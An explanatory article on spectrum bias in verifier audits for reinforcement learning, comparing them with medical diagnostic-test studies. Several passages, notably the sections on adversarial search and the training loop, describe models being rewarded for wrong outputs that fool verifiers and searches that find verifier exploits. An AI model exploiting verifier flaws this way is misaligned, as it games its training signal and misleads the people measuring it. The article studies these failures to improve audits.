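# Spectrum bias in verifier audits: how adding hard and adversarial cases distorts measured error rates

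## What is spectrum bias, and why does it matter when auditing a verifier?

Spectrum bias is the mistake of measuring how often a test errs on one mix of cases and then treating the result as its error rate on another mix. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers in the 1970s asked why diagnostic tests with excellent published results so often disappointed in ordinary clinics. Part of the reason was which patients the studies had included. The same problem now affects the automatic checkers that developers use to train AI models. Auditors often test a checker on difficult or deceptive outputs because they expect it to fail on them. The error rate they measure applies to that set of outputs and may differ greatly from the rate in everyday use.

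### Verifiers and audits

In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs earns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a verifier, an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each output (some authors say "grader"). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual loop. The model writes several responses to one prompt, the verifier gives each response a 1 or a 0, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If the verifier accepts two responses out of eight, the average is 0.25. The two accepted responses are then 0.75 above the average and the other six are 0.25 below it, so the update pushes the model towards the accepted two, whether or not they are correct.

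A verifier can be an answer matcher, which compares the final answer with a key; a test suite, which runs the model's program; or another language model acting as a judge. All three make mistakes. A matcher may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". A program may pass every test and still fail on inputs that the suite doesn't cover. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

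Nobody can find wrongly accepted outputs from the record of the training run alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method just described. They compare a situation where every response the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier gives identical rewards in both, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same kind of record, including the gradients. Any alarm based on that record must therefore go off equally often in both situations. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, but dropping this assumption would only make more possibilities consistent with the record.

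Information about correctness has to come from outside, and an audit supplies it. The auditor gives each of a number of outputs a gold label, a trusted judgement of whether the output is correct. The labelled outputs form the audit set. "Correct" needs a definition before the auditor counts errors. Gupta and Joshi point out that when a verifier accepts a right answer reached through faulty steps, this is an error if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, but not if the designer cares only about the final answer.

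### Four outcomes, three rates

Comparing the verifier's verdict with the gold label gives four possible outcomes. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 outputs, 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. The verifier accepts 540 of the correct outputs (true positives) and rejects the other 60 (false negatives). It accepts 20 of the wrong outputs (false positives) and rejects the other 380 (true negatives).

| Measure | Definition | In the example | Medical name |
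|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate | Share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts | 540 / 600 = 90% | Sensitivity |
| False positive rate | Share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts | 20 / 400 = 5% | 1 − specificity |
| Precision | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 540 / 560 = 96% | Positive predictive value |

The denominators are easy to confuse. Those 20 false positives are 5% of the wrong outputs, about 3.6% of the accepted outputs and 2% of all outputs in the audit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) prints counts beside many of its rates, and it gives the false negative rate as not applicable, rather than zero, when an audit contains no correct outputs. Ray also notes that a false positive rate of zero describes only the cases tested, not all possible outputs.

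Precision depends on the mix of correct and wrong outputs. Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 outputs had been correct, with recall still at 90% and the false positive rate still at 5%. The verifier would accept 90 correct outputs and 45 wrong ones, and precision would fall from 96% to 67%. Changing the proportion of correct outputs does not by itself change recall or the false positive rate, because recall is measured only on correct outputs and the false positive rate only on wrong ones. Both rates can still change, however, if the outputs within either group become harder to judge.

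Medical researchers once made the equivalent assumption that sensitivity and specificity depend on the disease and not on the population tested. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* (2017) traces this assumption to Ledley and Lusted and calls it false. The paper also finds that the usual definition of sensitivity, "the proportion of people with the disease who test positive", is incomplete because it doesn't specify which people.

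### Why error rates depend on the cases

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) gave the classic warning in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. They reviewed a series of investigations to learn why many tests had proved valueless after an optimistic introduction, and found two explanations. First, a test may seem better than it is at ruling a disease in or out if the study does not cover a broad enough range of people, both with the disease and without it. Second, results come out too favourable when the person who interprets the test and the person who establishes the true diagnosis do not work independently. An annotator who sees the verifier's verdict before choosing a gold label runs the same risk. The phrase "spectrum bias" came later, from writers who took up the discussion of patient spectrum, according to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) in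 *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also explain the mechanism. Doctors define many diseases by a threshold on a continuous quantity, such as a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 millimoles per litre for diabetes. The test measures that quantity with some error. A patient far above the threshold will test positive even if the measurement is rather poor, but a small error can misclassify a patient just above it.

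Some invented figures show how steep the difference can be. Let the measurement error follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A patient whose true level is 7.2 then has about a 34% chance of a reading below 7.0, and so of a missed diagnosis. At a true level of 8.0 the chance is about 2%. At 9.0 it is roughly 3 in 100,000. If every diabetic in the study has a true level of 9.0, sensitivity is practically 100%. If half of them are at 7.2, it is about 83%, with the same test and the same measurement error. In symbols:

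sensitivity = Σ s(x) · w(x)

Here s(x) is the chance that the test catches a patient whose true level is x, and w(x) is the share of the study's diseased patients who have that level. The manufacturer can improve s, but w depends on which patients the study recruits. Specificity works the same way, with a sum over people who do not have the disease.

Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on more than prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated one population with a single broad hump of values and another with two well-separated humps. With 20% of people diseased in both, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% in the single-hump population and 98% and 99% in the two-hump population, where fewer people were close to the line between diseased and healthy. They also describe errors that have less to do with measurement and arise from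 conditions that resemble the target disease. B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, may also be raised in kidney failure, so a study with many kidney patients among its controls without heart failure will record more false positives.

For many verifiers, nobody can say exactly how far an output lies from the boundary between right and wrong. The relevant distance depends on the features the verifier examines. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. Xin gave four mathematics checkers wrong answers that were off by exactly one. Three checkers rejected them all. The fourth allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every such answer when the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall false positive rate on these answers was 16.0% (206 out of 1,287), which is the share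 of test items with true values of 10,000 or more. The rate would have been 0% if the audit had used only small sums and 100% if it had used only six-figure sums.

The error rates of model judges also depend on the mix of cases, though less regularly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge solutions written by all 15, without an answer key. The judges recognised correct solutions less often as the problems became harder, but their success in catching wrong solutions depended more on which model had written them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its false positive rate was 32% on the first set and 83% on the second. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake, since weak models contradict themselves, whereas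 strong models tend to build a consistent argument on an early error. The figures do not carry over to answer matchers or test suites, because the judges worked without a reference answer and outside reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a model judge has no single false positive rate.

### Dr B's two studies

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences with a hypothetical family doctor, Dr B, who is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. About 10% of such patients have a bacterial infection. Dr B finds two published evaluations of the test.

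One is a case-control study, in which researchers recruit people with and without the disease separately. It included 40 patients with bacterial infections from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic in the same hospital. It reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The other evaluation tested a cross-section of the general population and reported a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

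Suppose Dr B tests 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are infected. On the hospital figures, the test correctly flags 97 of the infected patients and wrongly flags 27 of the other 900, so a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance (97 in 124) of being infected. On the general-population figures, the test flags 72 infected patients and 72 uninfected ones, so the chance is 50%. A doctor might well prescribe antibiotics at 78% and hesitate at 50%.

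Dr B has already allowed for prevalence, since both calculations use 10%, the right figure for the practice. The hospital study is still misleading because of the people it included. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course chapter, explains that case-control studies tend to pick subjects whose disease status is more clear-cut than in clinical practice. Infection is probably easy to identify in people ill enough to attend a hospital clinic and easy to rule out in people waiting to have a knee examined. Dr B's patients mostly fall somewhere in between, and many have viral colds.

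### Effect or bias?

Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias", because the hospital study could be accurate about the people it examined and mislead only when Dr B applies it to somebody else. "Spectrum effect" simply means that a test performs differently in different groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) mentions the same suggestion, on the grounds that an estimate from a narrow group is valid for that group.

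Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, keep both terms but draw the line elsewhere, following earlier work by Goehring and colleagues. They call any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect, and call it a spectrum bias only if the likelihood ratios also differ. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. Dr B starts from odds of 1 to 9. The hospital study implies a ratio of about 32, which brings the odds to roughly 3.6 to 1, the same 78% as before. The general-population study implies a ratio of 9, which brings them to 1 to 1. Because the ratios differ, Dr B's case is a spectrum bias under this narrower definition too.

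Elie and Coste concede that the word "bias" may mislead, because it usually implies a badly designed study. They keep the term because a doctor who uses figures from the wrong group of patients will get the wrong probability of disease. In their data on cervical smear tests, read under normal clinical conditions, a woman's age affected sensitivity or specificity but not the likelihood ratios in their final model, so they conclude that age had an effect but did not cause bias.

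This distinction is less clear than it sounds. A test also has a negative likelihood ratio, which applies to negative results, and for any test that is better than guessing, the two ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity exactly. If sensitivity truly differs between two groups, at least one of the ratios must differ too. "Effect without bias" can then only mean that there was too little data to show the change in the ratios, or that the change was too small to matter.

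The positive likelihood ratio alone is also insufficient for verifiers because it can stay the same while the training signal weakens. Suppose a verifier has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate on one set of outputs, but 72% and 8% on another. The ratio is 9 in both cases, so precision would be the same for any given share of correct outputs. But Gupta and Joshi report that when errors are random, the strength of the training signal scales with recall minus the false positive rate, which here falls by one fifth, from 0.80 to 0.64. The broader usage therefore suits verifiers better. In that usage, a spectrum effect is any variation in a verifier's error rates with the kind of case, and spectrum bias is the mistake of treating the rates from one mix of cases as the rates for another.

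### From patients to outputs

Almost every medical term has a counterpart in a verifier audit. The output corresponds to the patient, and its correctness corresponds to the disease. Pairing correctness with disease is odd, but it means that a positive test result corresponds to an accepted output. The verifier is the test, and the gold label is the reference standard, the trusted procedure (such as a biopsy) that determines who has the disease. Prevalence is the share of outputs that are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) already describes model judges by their sensitivity and specificity.

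Dr B's practice, where the test will be used, corresponds to the target distribution, which is the set of outputs that a reported error rate is meant to cover. This might be everything a model produces in a week of training, or all its answers to a set of problems. The analogy is weakest here because training pushes a model towards whatever the verifier accepts, whereas patients do not change their symptoms to suit the test. Gupta and Joshi observe that nearly all the verifier error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of outputs.

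An audit set drawn at random from the target distribution is a representative set, but it may contain few failures. If 70% of outputs are correct and the verifier accepts 1% of the wrong ones, a random sample of 1,000 outputs will contain about 300 wrong outputs and only about three false positives. Because failures may be scarce and gold labels can be expensive, auditors often build an enriched set, in which hard, borderline or adversarial outputs (those designed to fool the verifier) are more common than in the target distribution. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it also recreates Dr B's problem, usually in reverse. The hospital study made a test look better by leaving out the doubtful cases, so an audit that includes too many of them tends to make a verifier look worse.

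How the auditor chose the outputs largely determines whether the distortion can be corrected afterwards. Before labelling, a careful auditor sorts the outputs into strata, which are groups defined by an observable feature such as the problem's subject or the answer's length. The auditor also records each output's inclusion probability, the known chance it had of entering the audit set. These records make it possible to reweight the results by counting each audited output in proportion to the number of outputs it represents in the target distribution. An auditor who picked interesting failures by hand and kept no such records cannot reweight the results.

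## What did medicine learn from testing on easy and hard cases?

A doctor who has to use a study's figures, but suspects that it examined the wrong mix of patients, wants to know whether the figures are too high or too low, and by how much. The evidence from medical research is fairly clear about the direction of the error but much rougher about its size.

### Which way the error runs

*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains to emergency physicians the usual direction of five common biases. Spectrum bias, one of the five, can come from either the diseased group or the comparison group. When the diseased group consists of the "sickest of the sick", the study overstates sensitivity. When the comparison group consists of the "wellest of the well", it overstates specificity. A study can therefore recruit its diseased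 patients properly and still badly overstate specificity by using healthy volunteers as controls.

Kohn and colleagues' example for specificity is a study of B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, in emergency patients who were short of breath. The test was correctly negative in 76% of the 842 patients who did not have acute heart failure. But 72 of the 842 had a chronically weak left ventricle and were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their average level was 346 picograms per millilitre, compared with 110 for the other 770, and the cutoff for a positive test was 100. Kohn and colleagues calculate that specificity would have been about 82% without those 72 patients.

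These rounded figures imply that the test gave a false alarm for roughly 60 of the 72 patients. So fewer than 9% of the people without acute heart failure accounted for about 30% of the false positives. If such patients had made up half of that group, specificity would have been around 50%, with the same blood test and cutoff. Kohn and colleagues think the investigators were right to include them, because emergency doctors see patients like this.

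Leaving out unclear test results can have a similar effect. Two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, with a total of 146 patients, reported a sensitivity of 100% and a pooled specificity of 95%. Another study of 183 consecutive patients, which made the operator call every scan positive or negative, reported a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Kohn and colleagues suspect, but can't confirm, that the two smaller studies dropped the ambiguous scans, which would explain the difference. They recommend reporting unclear results as a separate category. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a stricter option, which is to count every unclear result as an error. Auditors of verifiers face the same choice when a program times out or an answer matcher cannot parse the answer.

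### Two worked examples of size

Elie and Coste's smear-test data show how much sensitivity and specificity can differ between two real populations. All 1,781 women had a smear and then colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Routine screening accounted for 1,320 of the women, and the other 461 were at a referral clinic because an earlier smear had looked abnormal. Under normal reading conditions, sensitivity was 70% and specificity 94% in the screening group, compared with 93% and 60% in the referral group.

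Sensitivity was higher and specificity lower at the clinic than in screening, so the clinic's patients were not simply easier or harder to classify. A plausible explanation is that the diseased women there had more obvious lesions, while the women without disease had cells that looked abnormal enough to get them referred. For the 1,250 screened women without disease, the screening specificity implies about 75 false alarms, while the clinic's specificity would imply 500.

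Part of the gap arose because the people reading the slides normally knew the patient's history. Two pathologists also read the slides separately without that information, then settled any disagreements. In these readings, sensitivity was 75% in screening and 89% in the clinic. Specificity was 92% in screening and 77% in the clinic, a gap of 15 percentage points, down from 34. Elie and Coste attribute the change to the missing context, although the second pathologist and the consensus step may also have contributed.

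Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, deliberately produced spectrum bias. Using blood samples from a population study in Tirschenreuth, Germany, they compared several antibody tests with a neutralisation assay, which measures how well a sample stops a safer stand-in for the virus from infecting cells. A score of 20 or more counted as positive. They then removed the 241 samples that scored between 1 and 100 and kept the 615 clear-cut ones. They had fixed these limits in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they did not choose the limits to get a dramatic result.

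| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all 856 samples | Sensitivity, 615 clear-cut samples | Specificity, all | Specificity, clear-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| In-house ELISA (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |

Removing the borderline samples lowered the share of positive samples that the YHLO test appeared to miss from 15% to 4%, and the share for the in-house test from 11% to 2%. Specificity hardly changed, but it was already close to its maximum. The figures without borderline samples were also close to those the manufacturers had published. Einhauser and colleagues think they were similar because developers in early 2020 mostly had blood from people with symptoms, some of them in hospital, and few samples from mild or symptomless infections.

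About half of the 856 samples came from people with at least one positive antibody test, compared with roughly a tenth of the 4,185 people in the full study. Einhauser and colleagues knew each person's chance of selection and weighted all the results to represent the full study, so the table shows the effect of dropping borderline samples, not the effect of this enrichment.

### Comparisons across many tests

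Striking examples don't show what usually happens, so researchers have compared studies of the same test that used different designs, mostly using the diagnostic odds ratio. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of (0.8 / 0.2) ÷ (0.2 / 0.8), or 16.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* summarises work by Lijmer and colleagues, who examined 184 studies and found that case-control designs inflated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling a ratio of 16 to 48 raises sensitivity and specificity only from 80% to about 87% each, but the apparent error rate still falls by more than a third, from 20% to 13%.

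Later evidence is less consistent. An analysis of 31 meta-analyses found that odds ratios were about 50% higher in studies that did not recruit consecutive patients. They were almost five times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies had used that design, and the confidence interval of 0.6 to 37 is compatible with no inflation. A larger comparison of 705 studies found no statistically significant average effect of case-control designs, and the effect varied a lot from one set of studies to another. The direction of the bias that Kohn and colleagues describe is well founded in theory, but dividing a particular study's odds ratio by three would not be a reliable way to correct it.

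The odds ratio can also hide a spectrum effect, because opposite changes in sensitivity and specificity partly cancel out. On the blinded reading of the smear tests, the odds ratio was about 34 in screening and 27 in the referral clinic, even though the share of healthy women who got a false alarm nearly tripled, from 8% to 23%.

A recent meta-analysis provides a counterexample. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of an automated test for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria, and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 100%. Four of the studies had used controls who were not suspected of having the disease. Without these four, sensitivity was 80% and specificity 99%, and Ye and colleagues concluded that the choice of controls had made no material difference.

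This is weaker evidence against spectrum bias than it may seem. Only five studies remained, and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%. Easy controls can inflate only specificity, which was already between 96% and 100% in individual studies. Biology may also explain the stability, since a tumour or another infection can resemble spinal tuberculosis on a scan without containing the bacterium's DNA. Which healthy people a study recruits matters less when no other condition is likely to cause a false positive.

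The definition of a true case mattered much more in these data. When Ye and colleagues pooled studies that relied on bacterial culture alone for diagnosis, specificity was 62%, probably because culture misses many real infections, and the DNA test's correct detections of them are then counted as false positives. An auditor with poor gold labels could similarly count a verifier's correct judgments as errors.

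### Enrichment on purpose

Unrepresentative samples can be a reasonable choice, although those discussed so far have mostly been a fault. Rutjes (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, accepts that a restricted range of patients may be an advantage early in investigating a new test, but says any overall evaluation should resemble a study of ordinary patients as closely as possible.

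Radiology researchers enrich their test sets with cancers because cancer is rare in screening. An American trial that compared digital mammography with film enrolled 49,528 women but found only 165 cancers (0.8%) among the 19,897 with dense breasts. Most manufacturers couldn't pay for a trial that large, so they run laboratory reader studies instead, in which radiologists interpret a few hundred stored images with a much higher proportion of cancers than they would see in practice.

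Gallas, Chen and colleagues, in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, tested what this does to the results. Most of the team worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses such studies when deciding whether to allow an imaging device on the market. They took images of women with dense breasts from the big trial and ran five reader studies with 20 radiologists in each. The studies differed in the share of cancers and the kind of non-cancers. The non-cancers were mostly ordinary in three studies and all "challenge" cases in the other two. Challenge cases were women without cancer whose original mammograms had led the trial's radiologists to ask for further examination, usually because something looked suspicious.

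| Setting | Share of cancers | Non-cancers | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 0.8% | Ordinary | 44–57% | 90–91% | 0.68–0.78 |
| Laboratory | 11% | Mostly ordinary | 68–69% | 59–61% | 0.70–0.73 |
| Laboratory | 27% | Mostly ordinary | 72–73% | 57–59% | 0.72–0.73 |
| Laboratory | 46% | Mostly ordinary | 75–77% | 53–55% | 0.71–0.74 |
| Laboratory | 26% | Challenge | 71–75% | 41% | 0.65–0.68 |
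| Laboratory | 45% | Challenge | 75–79% | 36% | 0.63–0.68 |

Each range covers film and digital images. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen non-cancer. It doesn't depend on how high a score the reader requires before recalling a patient.

Comparing the two studies with about 26% cancers isolates the effect of hard cases fairly well. Swapping ordinary non-cancers for challenge cases raised the false positive rate from about 42% to 59% and lowered AUC by 0.05 to 0.07. When the share of cancers increased, readers recalled more women both with and without cancer, so sensitivity rose and specificity fell, but AUC changed by no more than 0.02. AUC is often recommended for enriched studies because it changes little with prevalence. These results support that, but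 they also show that AUC changes with case difficulty.

Neither change explains the biggest difference in the table, which is between the laboratory and the trial. If readers in the 27% study recalled the few hard non-cancers at the challenge rate of 59%, they must also have recalled about 40% of the easy ones. The trial's radiologists had recalled only about 10% of all women without cancer, so adjusting the laboratory results for case mix would barely have narrowed the gap.

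The readers were behaving differently. Gallas and colleagues had told them roughly how common cancer was in each set. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and no patient would suffer from a needless recall. Gallas and colleagues cite an experiment by Evans and others in which radiologists marked more cases as cancer when half the patients on the list had cancer than when the same cases were mixed into their normal work.

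This part of the problem should be smaller for verifiers. A test suite gives a program the same verdict whatever else is in the audit set. A model judge that sees one output at a time cannot detect that the set is unusual unless the prompt or the outputs reveal it. For most verifiers, then, case mix is the main worry, and it is the part an auditor can hope to correct.

Comparisons made under artificial conditions evidently need checking, even when two methods are tested on the same cases, which is supposed to be the safest use of an enriched study. In the original trial, digital mammography beat film for women with dense breasts, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.68, but film was slightly ahead in all five laboratory studies. Enrichment may not be the cause, since the laboratory also used different image processing and uncalibrated monitors.

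### What regulators accept

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. It allows a field test under real clinical conditions, but acknowledges that this may be impractical when the disease is very rare. A laboratory study needs careful controls because clinical conditions are hard to recreate. A random sample might also contain very few patients from important subgroups, such as those with another relevant illness. For some of these products, US regulations require enough test cases from each such subgroup to estimate performance in it with a confidence interval.

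Another option is the "stress test", a test on the most challenging and complicated cases, according to RegDesk's summary of the guidance, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices*. Another summary, by the Digital Medicine Society, warns against overrepresenting particular subsets.

A field test can estimate how often the software and its users will err in practice, if the clinics are typical. A laboratory study with extra cancers can show whether radiologists do better with the software than without it on the same images. A stress test can show whether that advantage holds on difficult images, and subgroup results apply only to that subgroup. Of these designs, only the field test gives an overall error rate that a hospital could use without adjustment.

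### Too few hard cases, or too many

The classic medical studies had too few hard cases, whereas an enriched verifier audit has too many, so the rules of Kohn and colleagues apply in reverse. Adding many correct answers in unusual formats makes recall look too low, and adding many wrong answers that closely resemble right ones makes the false positive rate look too high.

A skewed study can still be informative if the direction of its bias is known. Kohn and colleagues argue that if a test gives many false positives among healthy medical students, it will have a serious problem with real patients, who have other illnesses that resemble the disease. In an audit enriched with hard cases, good results are safer to generalize than bad ones. A verifier that accepts very few of the difficult wrong outputs will probably accept few ordinary ones, but it may still do well in everyday use even if it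 accepts many difficult ones.

This reasoning holds only if the selected outputs are hard for the verifier being tested, and people sometimes misjudge this. For example, an answer that is off by one looks like a subtle error, but even the most lenient mathematics checker in Xin's study caught every such answer when the true value was small.

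## What do hard and adversarial cases reveal that a random sample misses?

Auditors add hard and adversarial cases mainly to find errors that are too rare to show up reliably in a random sample.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a particular failure occurs once in every 1,000 outputs. A random sample of 300 outputs has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of missing it entirely. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the auditor needs about 2,995 gold labels, the point at which 0.999^n falls to 0.05. Even that sample may contain only one or two examples.

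Such a rare failure can matter a lot in training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which describes how to train models to give answers such as matrices and inequalities, used 8,192 outputs per training step, with 32 responses to each of 256 problems. If the failure were a false positive, the verifier would reward it about eight times per step.

An audit can find no failures even when the true rate is above zero. By the rule of three, if none of n independent outputs shows the failure, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 2.996/n when p is small. An audit of 300 outputs with no failures is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 1%, ten times the rate in the example.

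Here n must count only the outputs that could have shown the failure. If 210 of the 300 outputs were correct, only the other 90 could have been false positives, and the limit on the false positive rate is 3/90, or 3.3%.

The rule also assumes that the outputs are independent, which is doubtful when several of them answer the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for verifier failures in groups of eight responses. At 0, the responses in a group would be no more alike than any others, and at 1, they would all fail or all pass. Shared problem difficulty may explain part of this correlation. A standard adjustment for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.53, or about 4.7. By this rough estimate, 2,400 outputs from 300 problems provide as much information as about 510 independent outputs, and the limit after zero failures is near 0.6%, not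 0.125%. Auditing one response per problem avoids this clustering.

A verifier can err often on a kind of output that is rare in a random sample. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback on faulty student programs. They typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time. A random audit of 300 items would include about 22 invalid ones. If the judge accepted 17 of them, the estimated false positive rate would be 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 90%.

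Enrichment helps most when failures cluster in a group of cases that the auditor can identify and sample. Suppose the one-in-1,000 failure occurs only when the answer is a set, and sets make up 2% of answers. The failure then affects 5% of sets, so labeling 59 random sets gives a 95% chance of finding it. But if the auditor guesses wrong and samples only matrices, no number of labels will reveal it.

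### Six ways to enrich an audit

Many verifiers compute a score and accept anything above a threshold. One option is to label the outputs that score just above or below it, where a slightly different threshold would change the verdict. This requires a graded score. A model judge can often provide one as the probability it gives to "yes", and a numeric matcher has one in the gap between the answer and the key, but an exact string matcher has none. The method misses errors that the verifier makes with high confidence.

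Another way to find hard cases is to run two verifiers and label the outputs on which they disagree. This needs a second verifier that fails in different ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* used this method to compare math-verify, a widely used rule-based answer matcher, with o3, an OpenAI model acting as a judge. The researchers sampled 200 disagreements, 100 in each direction, and kept the 168 on which two human annotators gave the same label. Math-verify was right in 10 cases (6%) and o3 in 158 (94%). These figures had to add up to 100%, because when two verifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right.

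Math-verify accepted 93 answers in the disagreement set, but only 5 were correct, a precision of 5%. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 99% for rule-based matchers on ordinary mathematics problems, whose answers tend to be simpler. The disagreement set is good evidence that o3 is usually right when it and math-verify differ. Math-verify's overall error rate also depends on how often the two differ and how often both are wrong, which this set cannot show.

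This approach misses errors that the verifiers share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges make such similar mistakes that they are equivalent to only about two independent judges. Jain and colleagues tried a rule that rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges objected. It caught only 31% of the invalid feedback, so at most three judges objected to each item in the other 69%.

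Auditors can also concentrate on tasks that models often fail. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of 15 models, with 64 attempts each, so this method can need a lot of computation as well as an answer key. Hard tasks yield many wrong outputs, which give auditors more chances to observe false positives. They can also expose false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no access to reference answers and rejected 49% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

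If the auditor uses the verifier under audit to measure success rates, the audit will tend to miss false positives, because a problem whose wrong answers the verifier accepts will look easy and be left out. The audit can still catch false negatives, since rejecting correct answers makes a problem look hard enough to include.

Replaying saved outputs that previously exploited the verifier takes little effort. Like a regression test, it shows whether a known weakness is still open, but it cannot find one that nobody has noticed.

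Constructed variants are test cases whose correctness follows from how the auditor made them. Adding a full stop to a correct answer leaves it correct, and adding 1 to a correct number makes it wrong, so neither case needs a human label. The auditor can use such variants to test thousands of small differences that a random sample would contain only by luck. The transformations have to do exactly what the auditor intends, and they can be harder to write than they look.

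Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, constructed cases for software and tool-use tasks and compared each case's intended label with the verdict of the task's existing verifier. They dropped 45 of their 267 tasks because the verifier or answer key had a confirmed defect. In 35 of the 45, the verifier counted skipped tests as passes.

Adversarial search looks for wrong outputs that the verifier will accept. The auditor needs permission to query the verifier many times and a trusted way to label the outputs found. Ray ran such searches against deliberately faulty verifiers, using a fixed pool of response templates. In mathematics, 94 of 100 searches found an exploit within two queries, and all 100 did within four.

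Ray also tried an adaptive version, which kept the outputs that the faulty verifier accepted and a stricter one rejected, altered them and tested them again. After one round, the share of outputs that exploited the verifier rose from 51% to 100% in mathematics and from 53% to 100% in code, even though the verifiers had not changed. A success rate from adversarial search therefore depends on the search as much as on the verifier, although a single success proves that a weakness exists. A failed search does not prove that a verifier has no weakness. None of Ray's searches found an exploit in the stricter verifiers, but the searches used only the templates in the pool.

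### Xin's audit of answer matchers

Xin made the most systematic use of constructed variants, applying 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers. Rejecting a variant that kept the answer's meaning, such as one with an added newline, counted as a false negative, and accepting one that changed the meaning counted as a false positive. Xin excluded errors where the right verdict depends on the verifier's stated scope, such as errors on boxed answers. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers: two configurations of math-verify, a string matcher from the DeepSeek-Math project, and a "cascade" that compares answers first as text, then as numbers and finally as algebra.

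The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten correct answers. The two configurations of math-verify accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, and gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites. Both rejected the fraction 1/2 when it was followed by a full stop. For the default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrongful rejections.

That last figure partly reflects which variants Xin tested. Whitespace and punctuation variants made up half of the relevant cases (15,704 of 31,266), and the default configuration rejected 37.2% of them. It rejected a similar share of answers in set notation (37.5%), but there were only 634 of these, so they made up just 3.8% of the rejections. Set notation could cause more rejections than whitespace and punctuation for a model that mostly answers with sets.

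The choice of reference answers mattered too. Xin wrote 2,000 synthetic ones because sets and intervals were rare in the existing datasets. Without the synthetic answers, the string matcher's acceptance rate fell from 95.2% to 87.8%, half a point behind the cascade, which took first place. Xin concludes that the ordering is preserved, but it held only for the two math-verify configurations at the bottom.

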